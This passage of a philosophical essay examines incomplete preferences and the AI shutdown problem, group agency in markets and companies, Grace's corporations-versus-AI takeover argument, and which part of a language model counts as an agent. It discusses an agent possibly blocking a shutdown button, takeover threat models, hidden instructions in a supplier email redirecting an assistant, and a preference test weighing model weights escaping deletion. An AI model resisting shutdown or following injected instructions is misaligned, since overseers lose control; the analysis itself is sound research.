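This led Thornley to a dilemma for Wentworth and Lorell. A far-sighted agent already avoids the loss, so it has no need to complete its preferences. A short-sighted agent suffers the loss but never learns that pepperoni was available, so it has no reason to change. He thought the argument supports a weaker conclusion, about far-sighted designers choosing preferences for a short-sighted machine. Wentworth and Lorell had said that evolution or the training process might play the designer's part. Thornley answered that human designers who want a machine to accept shutdown can choose to leave gaps in its preferences.

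Wentworth answered that an agent that plans ahead may still not know which offers will arrive. Thornley thought this changed little. If the agent doesn't know whether pepperoni will be offered later, accepting anchovy is a gamble, and the agent may also have a preferential gap between that gamble and the mushroom pizza. For example, someone who can't choose between accountancy and music needn't choose music just because it comes with a small chance of an accountancy job that pays a dollar more.

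The randomised contract itself raises a harder problem for Thornley. Suppose that a single agent has the gaps. If it starts with mushroom, the contract leaves it with anchovy. If it starts with anchovy, it either keeps it or ends with pepperoni. In each case the agent doesn't prefer what it gets to what it would have had without the contract, but its overall chances have improved. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss gambles with this structure in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They argue that a rational agent must prefer the gamble with the better chances, against a rival principle on which it may be content with either. If they are right, the agent ought to want the contract. But it can prefer one gamble to another and still have no preference between a definite anchovy pizza and a definite pepperoni one, so this doesn't show that its gaps must disappear for good.

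In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) gave proofs that support much of Thornley's position. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any of them that was not worse than another plan at an earlier stage. He proved that an agent that applies this rule while reasoning backwards from the end is invulnerable, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

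Such an agent might still come to act more and more like a utility maximiser as its past choices rule out later options. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices may lie ahead, because picking a plan arbitrarily is different from preferring it. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule halfway between hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it ever preferred hay to water. Some trammelling can occur when unforeseen options appear, but Petersen found that at least one option from each class always remains open if the options divide into classes and are comparable only within their own class.

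That condition fits the preferences Thornley wants to give machines much better than it fits markets. The pizza menu breaks it, because everyone ranks sausage above both mushroom and anchovy, while mushroom and anchovy are not comparable with each other. Markets break it in the same way, because every trader can prefer an outcome that gives all of them more of everything to two outcomes that are not comparable with each other. Petersen's proof that an agent can be invulnerable doesn't need the condition, but his limit on trammelling does.

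In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen had moved the problem to the agent's initial choice of plan. If an agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then acts as though it had complete preferences, he argued, it makes little difference that it could have picked another. He feared that in the shutdown case the agent might settle on a plan that includes keeping people away from the button. Petersen answered that the agent's willingness to pick either plan is what matters, because an agent that doesn't mind which plan it gets won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. He agreed that a safe machine would need other safeguards as well.

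Petersen also said that building a group out of subagents differs from building one agent whose preferences have gaps, and that subagents might well collude. The difference is the important point for markets, and it weakens Thornley's dilemma. In the pizza example, John and David start with mushroom and will be offered anchovy, then pepperoni. If each looks after only himself, David will veto pepperoni once they have anchovy, because 3 is more than 2. John foresees this and vetoes anchovy. They keep mushroom, worth 2 to John and 1 to David, when they could have had pepperoni, worth 3 and 2. Even perfect foresight doesn't help them, because neither can decide for the pair. A single agent could carry out the plan by itself, but the two traders need David to make a binding promise not to veto pepperoni. Soares and Wentworth's case is therefore stronger for markets than for machines.

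Later exchanges have mostly been about machines. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth (2023) repeated that incomplete preferences tend to become complete, and treated this as an obstacle for any solution like Thornley's. In his earlier reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley had conceded a related weakness. An agent with a gap in its preferences may have no reason to object if something fills it, whereas an agent with a definite preference usually has a reason to protect it.

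Thornley has nonetheless continued with the idea. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, revised July 2026), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, where length means the time until shutdown. Such an agent might prefer earning more money to earning less before a shutdown on Friday, but would have no preference between shutdown on Friday and shutdown on Monday. He proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will ignore how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time. His proposal does not stop a group of traders from pooling their interests.

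### Secrets, beliefs and lawyers

Traders who would gain from a contract may still fail to agree on one. When the pizza starts as anchovy three times in four and John always gives way, both gain if David gives way with any probability between one sixth and two thirds, not just one third. John wants this probability to be as high as possible, while David wants it low. David may therefore claim to care more about anchovies than he does, and John has a similar reason to exaggerate what he is giving up. If both exaggerate too much, they may reject a deal that would have helped them.

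In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules can fully solve this problem. Their theorem concerns a seller and a buyer who each know only what the good is worth to themselves, when neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. If both are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal, no way of bargaining will produce a sale in every case where the buyer values the good more than the seller does. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars, the best possible rules allow a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 dollars higher than the seller's. This captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent.

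The theorem is less damaging to the contracts argument than it may seem. It doesn't apply when everyone knows that a gain exists, as Alice and Bob do when they can collect two extra peppers between them. The contract that leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged also works even if neither knows how strongly the other feels, since it needs only their shared preference for pepperoni over mushroom. But someone has to know that they share it, and in a large market, where each trader knows little about what the others want, mutually useful contracts are hard to find.

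Differing beliefs can also prevent a deal. With the utilities in the table, John gains from the contract only if he thinks David will give way more than half as often as John does. David gains only if he thinks he himself will give way less than twice as often as John. Suppose John believes that mushroom and anchovy are equally likely to come first, while David believes anchovy is nine times as likely. John then needs $q$ to be more than half of $p$, and David needs it to be less than about 22 percent of $p$, so no pair of probabilities suits both.

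Wentworth and Lorell noticed this difficulty and suggested that bets or insurance might get round it. John could bet David that the pizza will start as mushroom, at odds both consider favourable, and the expected winnings could make up for a contract that one of them dislikes. This helps when the two have simply come to different conclusions, but less so when David suspects that John is offering the bet because he has already seen the pizza.

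An agreement between thousands of traders about every offer they might ever receive would also take an enormous amount of negotiation, unlike a pizza contract between two people, and somebody would have to check that the traders kept it. If this work outweighs the benefits of the contract, even traders with no secrets and identical beliefs will sensibly keep their vetoes.

### What this means for real markets

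Contracts would remove the hidden state from Alice and Bob's market. When the outsider offered 30,000 peppers for one mushroom, the market's later choices depended on who got the windfall. Suppose they had agreed instead to split all their wealth, 48 percent to Alice and 52 percent to Bob, whoever made the trade. A mushroom would then trade for about 4.6 peppers in either case, and the market would accept five.

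If each of them is equally likely to hear of the offer first, both expect to be better off with this agreement than without it. An even split would not have worked, because Bob could expect slightly more without an agreement. With the shares permanently fixed, the pair becomes the single consumer of Eisenberg's theorem, with a utility function over total peppers and mushrooms. Soares is right about this market, as long as the agreement holds.

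It might not, because Alice has to hand over about half of any windfall, which gives her less reason to look for one and some reason to hide it if she finds it. Real traders also can't sell most of what their future wealth depends on. Few people can sell a share of their future wages or insure themselves against a disappointing career, and nobody can sign on behalf of investors who have not yet been born. Economists call a market complete when people can buy and sell payments that depend on any event that might affect them. Existing markets are a long way from meeting the condition in Wentworth and Lorell's alternative title, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

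They teased economists who say that real markets have no representative agent by asking, "why aren't you rich yet?" If traders are missing gains that a contract would give them, a third party could design the contract and take a cut. Some people do make a living this way, including insurers, investment banks and the lawyers who arrange mergers. But some contracts would cost more to arrange than they would gain. A financier won't spend two dollars on negotiation and monitoring to create one dollar of benefit. A market can therefore lack a representative agent for a very long time without offering anybody easy money.

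The argument is best read as describing a pressure on markets towards becoming a single agent, which is stronger the more easily traders can find, write and enforce contracts. Soares accepted much of this about present systems. He agreed that many of them are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding exploitation, but his stronger claims were about agents far more capable than today's traders. Wentworth, answering a reader of *Why Not Subagents?*, said he was curious whether competition had already pushed markets most of the way to having a utility function.

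When people expect large and regular gains from acting together, they seldom try to write contracts across a whole market. More often they form a company, and its members give up many of their vetoes in return for a wage or a share of the profits.

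## Is a company or other organisation an agent?

A company can act in cases where the members of a market would veto one another. Whether that makes it an agent depends partly on whether its decisions are consistent with one another. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that this consistency is hard to achieve, because people who are each consistent can easily vote for an inconsistent set of decisions.

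### Three directors and a factory

Suppose three directors must decide whether their company should build a factory. They all agree that it should if and only if demand will last and the company can afford the loan.

| Director | Will demand last? | Can we afford the loan? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | yes | yes | yes |
| Tom | yes | no | no |
| Ruth | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

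Each director reasons correctly, but if the board votes on every question, the majority will hold that both conditions are met and that the company should not build. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most of the judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant broke it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. The board can follow its vote on the factory and not build it, or follow its votes on the two conditions and build it against the wishes of two of the three directors.

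List and Pettit give a sharper example of this conflict. The workers who own a company are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If there are three workers and each doubts a different claim, every claim gets two votes out of three, but nobody favours the sacrifice. This couldn't happen with only two claims, because majorities for both would take at least four yes votes, so at least one of the three workers would have to accept both.

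A rough calculation suggests that the dilemma is not rare. If each director tossed a coin to answer each of the two questions about the factory, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 equally likely patterns of votes, or about 9 percent. In a very large meeting of shareholders who also voted by coin toss, the chance would be close to 25 percent. Real directors influence one another and read the same reports, so the true frequency could be higher or lower.

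### Why another voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They wanted a group's judgments to be complete, so that for every claim on the agenda the group accepts either the claim or its denial. They also wanted the judgments to be consistent, and to include everything on the agenda that follows from them. Their theorem is that no rule for combining the members' judgments guarantees all this while meeting three conditions:

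- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are complete, consistent and closed under logic in the same way.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on what the members think of that claim, and depends on it in the same way for every claim.

The factory vote is almost a proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, any two claims with equally many supporters must get the same verdict. Three claims have two supporters each: that demand will last, that the company can afford the loan, and that these are not both true. The board must therefore accept all three or reject all three. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. If it rejects all three, rejecting the third commits it, by completeness, to accepting that demand will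 last *and* the company can afford the loan. That implies that demand will last, which the board has rejected.

The proof extends to any larger odd number of directors. If the extra directors are added in pairs, one who accepts both reasons and one who rejects both, the three claims still have equal support. With an even number of directors, half can accept both reasons and half can reject both. "Both are true" and its denial then have equal support, so the board must accept both of these claims or neither.

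Systematicity is the most controversial of the conditions, as List and Pettit admit. Later theorems, several of which Mongin (2012) reviews, reach similar conclusions from weaker conditions, though often only for claims with tighter logical connections.

### How a company gets round the theorem

A company that wants consistent judgments has to give something up. It can drop systematicity by having members vote only on the reasons and deriving the conclusion from the results. Its decisions are then consistent, but they can differ from what most or even all members think should be done. The board builds the factory although most directors oppose it, and the workers buy the safety guard although all of them would have voted against it.

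Someone still has to choose which claims count as reasons. Tom might argue that the factory is obviously a bad idea, so the board should work backwards and conclude that it can't afford the loan. List and Pettit found no neutral way to settle such disagreements. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore have a lot of influence, and a board that follows the procedure will be consistent but may still be wrong.

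Companies also drop anonymity, by giving some people more authority than others. If a company simply adopts its chief executive's judgments, its judgments are as consistent as the chief executive's. List and Pettit think directors of corporate bodies usually have an implicit power to overrule members' expressed views to keep the body from contradicting itself, though shareholders could still revolt.

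Another solution is to accept only claims with very wide support. With $k$ claims to decide, requiring a majority of more than $(k-1)/k$ ensures consistency. Fewer than one member in $k$ then dissents from each accepted claim, so at least one member accepts them all, even if no one dissents from more than one. Since that member is consistent, the accepted claims are too. The factory vote has three claims, so each would need more than two thirds of the votes, which on a board of three means unanimity. None gets that, so the board decides nothing. List and Pettit warn that most groups run like this would be in "a state of suspended animation".

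Wentworth's committee of vetoes works in much the same way. The resulting gaps in preferences aren't a problem for a market, because Alice and Bob can own different baskets of goods. But a company has to make a single decision about whether to build a factory, even if Priya wants it and Tom and Ruth don't.

The connected questions seldom come up on the same day. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. It may have made the first two decisions by majority vote, but it can't decide the third independently unless it is willing to revise the others. A company that has announced a dividend and then a takeover faces the same constraint when it decides how much to borrow. It needs records of its decisions and someone to check new ones against them.

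### Is the group more than its members?

In a later book, *Group agency*, List and Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be agents in addition to the people who belong to them. A group agent is an organised group that forms its own judgements and goals and acts on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent must have states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like things to be, and must be able to act on its surroundings in line with both.

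List bases his argument that some groups really meet these conditions on how social scientists explain them. Economists treat firms as having beliefs and goals, and international relations scholars treat states the same way. He claims that they couldn't make sense of these organisations otherwise. If a scientific explanation can't do without some property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real, as it is for gravity. The argument excludes pedestrians on a street, and List also excludes workers on strike, because their individual decisions are enough to explain what they do. A company with internal quarrels can still qualify if explaining its overall behaviour requires treating it as having beliefs and goals.

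We may not need the company's beliefs to explain the factory, because a patient economist could instead list the directors' votes and the rule that combined them. The philosopher Leo Townsend raises a related worry about Pettit's theory. Pettit rejects the idea, which he traces to Hegel, that a higher force animates a group and gives it a single centre of agency. He wants group agents to be unmysterious but also not redundant, and Townsend doubts that he can have both.

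Dennett's Wall Street example suggests that a company can be an agent. Many different patterns of votes can lead a company to build the same factory, and an outsider who knows the company's published reasons and usual procedure can predict the decision without knowing who voted for what. This regularity exists whether or not anyone calls the company an agent. The prediction gets worse as the procedure gets looser, so agency is a matter of degree.

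A group agent can still fall far short of a utility maximiser. Suppose Priya ranks three projects A, B, C, Tom ranks them B, C, A, and Ruth ranks them C, A, B. Two directors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The board's preferences are therefore circular, and a consultant who charged for each change of plan could take its money as Gustafsson's dean took the recruit's. Boards can prevent this by refusing to reopen a vote, but then the order of voting determines the result. The board chooses C if it first compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, but it chooses A if it starts with B and C.

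### The firm as a web of contracts

Many economists think it is a mistake to look for a company's own beliefs and goals. Jensen and Meckling (1976) made the most influential statement of this view in *Theory of the Firm*. To them, a company is a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. Like a market's, its behaviour results from many people with conflicting aims reaching some kind of balance. They observed that people often mistake organisations for persons, but rarely make that mistake about the wheat market.

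Their central case is a manager who owns part of the company. Suppose a grander office would cost 100,000 dollars and give the manager 70,000 dollars' worth of pleasure. A manager who owns the whole company won't buy it. After selling 40 percent of the shares, the same manager bears only 60,000 dollars of the cost, and so buys it. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares, so the manager may invite auditors in to get a better price. Only the ownership of the shares has changed, but an observer might think the company had developed a taste for grand offices. Alice and Bob's market behaved the same way when wealth moved between them.

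This is a good description of what holds a company together, but it leaves out some differences between companies and markets, the best known of which is authority. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that a worker who moves from one department to another does so because he is ordered to, not because prices have changed. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) replied that an employer has no more power over a worker than a shopper has over a grocer. The shopper can tell the grocer to hand over tuna instead of bread, and can "fire" him by shopping elsewhere.

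A worker can usually reject the whole job by leaving, whereas a trader can reject each deal separately. An employee who wants to keep working for a company can't usually stop it from building a factory. The law also treats market dealings differently from dealings within a company. A customer can sue a supplier that fails to deliver, but if one division of a company fails to deliver to another, courts generally leave the matter to management.

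Procedures and records also matter to whether an organisation is an agent. A company has budgets, minutes and accounts, and its promises stay in force after the people who made them retire. The price of mushrooms reflects what thousands of traders think, but nobody has to reconcile it with last month's price or give reasons for it. A market's past also affects its choices, but no trader is responsible for making those choices consistent.

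Unlike the wheat market, a company can own property, owe money and appear in court under its own name. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups can bear a responsibility that doesn't reduce to that of their members. He takes this to support corporate liability in civil and even criminal law, since a group can cause harm that its members' individual shares of blame don't fully account for.

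Whether an organisation is an agent depends more on authority, procedures and records than on legal liability. A shell company with a bank account and no staff can be sued but does very little that needs explaining, while a well-run criminal gang may form plans and carry them out without any legal existence. The contracts that Jensen and Meckling describe are how a group comes to act on one set of judgments when its authority, procedures and records are strong, but if these are weak, the group is more like a market.

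### Do companies maximise profit?

List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does. Profit is a single scale, and companies measure it constantly. Whether real companies maximise it is an empirical question, which pricing data can help answer because shops record every sale.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, studied scanner data from 73 chains of supermarkets, drugstores and general stores between 2006 and 2014. They estimated how sensitive customers in different stores were to price, and compared the prices that chains charged with the prices that would have earned them the most. In the simplest model, the best price is

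$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}\,c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of supplying one more unit and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If $\varepsilon$ is 3 in one store and 2 in another, the first should charge 1.5 times the cost and the second twice the cost.

Most chains instead charged almost the same prices in rich and poor areas, and in places with many or few competitors. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain lost about 16 million dollars of profit a year by doing this. Differences *between* chains fitted the model much better, as chains whose customers were less sensitive to price overall tended to charge more. Companies therefore seem to have adjusted their general level of prices fairly well while ignoring differences among their own stores.

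People in the industry said that managers were slow to change their habits, and that chains worried about their image if customers found different prices in different branches. If customers really would punish a chain for this, uniform prices cost less than the estimate suggests. Pricing mistakes also often cost little, so a company can be quite far from the best policy without much effect on its accounts. In the model, a store with $\varepsilon = 2$ and a cost of 1 dollar should charge 2 dollars, but charging 1.70 loses it only about 3 percent of its profit on the item.

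*More than a Penny's Worth* (Strulov-Shlain, 2023) found a similar lapse in data on about 3,500 products from 25 American chains. Shoppers reacted to a rise from $4.99 to $5.00 as though it were more than 20 cents. Every chain took some advantage of this by ending prices in 99 cents, but they priced as if the effect were much smaller than it was, and lost between 1 and 4 percent of their potential gross profit. Brand image is a less convincing explanation here, because the chains were already using such prices.

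The most direct evidence on whether a company acts as a single decision-maker comes from a study of a large American airline. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, had access to the airline's internal data and models. One department chooses the menu of fares, another forecasts demand, and a standard rule combines the two to determine which fares are on sale. They found that a model of the airline as one rational decision-maker explained its prices poorly, but they could explain the prices by taking account of the separate departments and what each was trying to do.

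Profit is still a useful guide to what companies do. A forecaster who assumes that a supermarket chain wants to make money will be right about most of its large decisions. But List's comparison fits the firm in the economist's model better than it fits the airline. Real companies seem to be pseudo-agents in Grace's sense. They push steadily towards profit but miss some fairly easy profits, often because the people who could collect them work in different departments or follow a rule that has worked well enough.

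### An argument that proves too much

Since large companies can do things that no individual can, they offer a test for predictions about powerful AI. Grace takes the standard argument for AI catastrophe and rewrites it with corporations in the place of AI systems:

1. Corporations will be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable.
2. Their goals will be terrible for humanity. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goal, and one that cares only about revenue might be useful for a while and then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in openly harmful ways.
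3. Corporations with bad goals will take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually collecting power and resources.

Grace thinks this reasoning identifies real problems, but few people conclude that corporations are about to end the human race. If the reasoning fails for corporations, it needs something more before anyone can trust it for AI. She considers three replies: corporations consist of people, who can restrain them; they aren't clever enough; and they aren't coherent enough. Any of these may be correct, but she argues that the original argument must then state the condition that makes corporations an exception and show that AI systems won't meet it.

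The reply about people is weaker than it sounds if it means that a company will share its members' values, because List and Pettit's workers end up with a policy that none of them supports. A company's dependence on people does protect the public, because those who carry out its decisions can refuse, resign or go to the newspapers. This check works badly when each employee sees only a small, harmless-looking part of the plan, and it would weaken further if machines did most of the work.

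Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, rely mainly on the difference in capability between corporations and AI. A corporation contains only a small part of humanity, its members only partly share its aims, and it loses a great deal to poor coordination. It therefore has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else together. Jenner and Treutlein worry that economic competition could lead to very bad results in the long run, but they expect this to happen much more slowly than progress in AI, if it happens at all.

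This reply changes the argument it defends. Grace had defined superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and by that standard a big company is already superhuman at many things. She points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann among them. Jenner and Treutlein instead argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, and that methods of control may fail before then. Grace wanted conditions of this kind to be stated. They are claims about how AI will develop, and they don't follow from the fact that a system pursues goals.

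*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* questions whether corporations are the right comparison, since the most powerful human organisations are states, whose record is much less comforting. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on many people. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. Corporations may have behaved better partly because governments restrain them, for instance by not letting them own nuclear weapons. If so, their good record is weak evidence about how an AI system would behave if nothing stronger could restrain it.

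That leaves coherence as a possible reason why companies are safe. The evidence on pricing supports the claim that companies are less coherent than an ideal agent, but it doesn't show that this makes them safe. Anyone who thinks it does has to explain why AI systems would be more coherent than companies. One possible reason is that a program might be able to rewrite itself, whereas a company that reorganises still has employees with aims of their own.

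Jenner and Treutlein call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, and they deliberately leave utility maximisation out of their argument. They reason that if a system reliably achieves something that all of humanity has failed to do, it must have found a way that people have not, and many such ways involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. On this view, a pseudo-agent as disorderly as a supermarket chain could still be dangerous if it were capable enough.

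## Is a language model an agent, and if so, which part of it?

A company has a name, members and records of its decisions, so people who ask whether it is an agent at least know what they are asking about. This is much less clear with a language model. Suppose a bakery uses an AI assistant, Pip, to buy its flour. Every morning a program shows the assistant yesterday's sales and its own earlier notes, and lets it email suppliers. "Pip" could mean the model that a technology company trained, the cheerful character who signs the emails, this morning's exchange of messages, or the whole arrangement that has bought flour since March.

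The model itself only calculates how likely each possible token, a word or part of a word, is to come next in a given text. Another program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train a model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant.

### Four candidates

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine the model's predictions. Thousands of other businesses may use the same weights as the bakery. The weights store only what the model learned in training, which includes a lot about flour but nothing about this bakery. They last as long as someone keeps the file, and using the model doesn't change them. If the weights had a goal of their own, the model would push towards the same outcome in very different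 conversations, whichever character it was playing.

Pip the character has the goals that its description and behaviour suggest, such as keeping the bakery supplied and staying on good terms with the millers. Its memory holds what someone in its position would know, which can be much less than the information stored in the model. For example, the same model could play a medieval baker who has never heard of electricity. A character can also outlast a particular model, as a fictional detective can outlast the first actor to play him.

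A single conversation gets its goals from its text, and its memory is the text so far. When it ends, nothing carries over to the next conversation unless someone copies it. The bakery could hold two conversations with Pip at once, and neither would contain anything from the other.

The last candidate is the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. This system's goals are mostly written down, for example as an instruction never to hold less than three days' flour, and its memory is a folder of notes. It persists while the software keeps running, even if the bakery switches to a different model, much as a company outlasts its staff because it has records and procedures.

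It matters whether people who call a language model an agent mean its weights, a single conversation, the character or the scaffolded system. Suppose that on Monday Pip promises a miller to buy twenty sacks, the note recording the promise goes missing, and on Tuesday Pip buys from someone else. The weights never contained the promise, and the conversation in which Pip made it is over, so only the character or the scaffolded system could have broken it.

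### Simulators and role play

Early discussion concentrated on the weights and the character. In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher, janus, published "Simulators", an influential essay about models such as GPT-3, which developers had trained only to predict text. The essay compared such a model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its output to things that obey those laws. Physics governs people without sharing their aims, and a model can likewise continue a speech by a tyrant or by his victim without sharing the aims of either. On this account the characters may be agents, but the model that simulates them is not.

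Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar suggestion in 2023, describing chatbots as playing a role. They used the game of twenty questions to show how a model differs from a human actor. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model doesn't have to settle on an object at the start. If a user asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. Shanahan and his colleagues suggested that a model in conversation similarly keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the text grows.

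In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, and mean something only within a game of make-believe. People can still learn facts from such a game. Someone who says that Lecce is in the heel of Italy's boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but the listener finds out where Lecce is. Mallory connects this with how people learn from scientific instruments, which are informative without having beliefs.

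These accounts easily explain how one model can play characters who want opposite things, but they are less helpful about what those characters share. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activity, to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. A probe trained on the ordinary helpful assistant also worked on very different characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the reverse of the assistant's. When they changed the activity that the probe measured in Gemma, the model's choices changed too.

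The characters are therefore not entirely separate. The weights seem to contain shared machinery for representing the current character's preferences, while the character determines what those preferences are. This shared machinery doesn't imply that there is a hidden agent with its own preferences behind all the characters.

### Chalmers and the conversation thread

In a comment on the pauldfr blog, a reader named Simon suspects that people talk of role play because they are misguidedly looking for one set of beliefs and desires to attribute to a whole model. He would attribute them to individual agents, roughly one per conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a similar position in 2025 in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

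Chalmers avoids the question of whether language models have real minds by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that flour is running low if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a system with that belief. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, except that Dennett thinks being interpretable in this way is all there is to having a belief, while Chalmers leaves open whether real belief requires more. Chalmers describes the systems people talk to as "at least quasi-agents".

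*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarises four candidates for what has these quasi-beliefs: the model, a piece of hardware running it, a virtual copy or a thread. The abstract model is a poor candidate because it is the same for everyone, while different users' chatbots have different quasi-beliefs. Hardware is also a poor candidate because a busy service spreads its work over many machines, so one computer may write Pip's first reply and another its second. Chalmers chooses the thread, a series of steps linked by memory of the conversation, possibly run on different machines.

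Chalmers compares this with an online shopping cart, as *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains. Computers around the world help maintain an Amazon cart, so it has no single physical location. Yet customers can put a book in it and find the book there later, and nobody says the cart isn't real. He also draws parallels with *Severance*, a television series about office workers who have one body but separate memories for work and home.

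According to Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the processing behind a chatbot is too spread out for its character to be one continuing mind. Several language models may contribute to a single conversation. Keeling and Street disagree and argue that characters could plausibly have minds and continue over time.

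Birch's point is a stronger objection to attributing a conscious mind than to attributing agency in Dennett's sense. A company can carry out a plan even when a different person writes each letter. Likewise, if a conversation passes from one model to another and the second continues the first one's plan, an observer can keep predicting the conversation in the same way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that everyday practice gives people some reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, if they understand these in an undemanding sense, but that claims about consciousness need much more caution. Congdon, by contrast, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and passes over the more interesting question of experience.

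The thread is a good candidate for the part that remembers. Pip's notes could link one morning's conversation to the next, which would make the scaffolded system one long thread. But the thread doesn't explain why such similar preferences appear in conversations that share no memory.

### Are language-model agents normal agents?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that any of these things is stable enough to be an ordinary agent. In their view, anyone who wants to call something an agent must first be able to tell it apart from its surroundings. It must also remain the same thing during one run and from one run to the next, and neither its behaviour nor its description should contradict itself. They argue that four features of language models interfere with this:

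- Language models are stateless, meaning that they keep no record between one call and the next. If the scaffold doesn't show the model Monday's promise to the miller, the model can't take it into account on Tuesday. Any continuity depends on whoever selects and summarises the earlier text.
- They are stochastic, meaning that chance affects their output. The same prompt might lead to an order for twenty sacks on one run and thirty on another, so an observer can't easily tell a settled trait from a lucky draw.
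- They are sensitive to wording. A trivial change of phrase can produce a very different response, and the description of an agent's role can lose influence as more text piles up. A supplier's email with instructions hidden in it might change what Pip is trying to do.
- They deal with the world only through language. Pip receives a report about the shelves and never sees them, so ambiguous or misleading text can change what it treats as real. The agent's own description is also just more text, which makes it hard to say where the agent stops and its environment begins.

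Perrier and Bennett think scaffolds reduce these problems but don't solve them. A memory file only adds text to the model's input. If two assistants use the same model and overlapping files, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. Tools leave useful logs, but the model still generates the commands through a random process that is sensitive to wording, and one contradictory token can ruin a plan. Perrier and Bennett conjecture that anything that makes a system more stable unavoidably makes it less versatile.

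They consider the objection that people and companies are inconsistent too. They reply that a human stays the same human no matter how anyone describes them, and that a company persists because of reliable legal practices. But the company example helps their opponents. If practices and records outside any member's head can make a company persist, then well-kept files and fixed procedures should be able to do the same for Pip. The scaffold may do this badly, but that is a fault in a particular system.

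The other features also differ in importance. Randomness alone doesn't stop something from being an agent, since a good poker player bluffs at random, and a scaffold can average over several runs. Sensitivity to wording is more serious because it can affect the goal itself. A forged invoice may fool a clerk, but the clerk will rarely adopt the forger's goals because of a sentence in it. Perrier and Bennett accept that the importance of these problems is largely an empirical question, and they want developers to measure, both before and after release, how well a system keeps its identity. Most of the research they cite dates from 2024 or earlier.

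### How orderly are the preferences?

*Utility Engineering* is the best-known attempt to measure whether language models have consistent preferences. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible events from a list of 500. In one pair, the options were OpenAI's model weights escaping permanent deletion and a child surviving a terminal illness. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

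They then assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. Call the average utility of outcome $x$ $a_x$ and its variance $v_x$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{a_x - a_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

The probability that the model chooses $x$ should then equal the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the averages are one unit apart and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to a model's answers, then tested how well the fit predicted answers they had left out.

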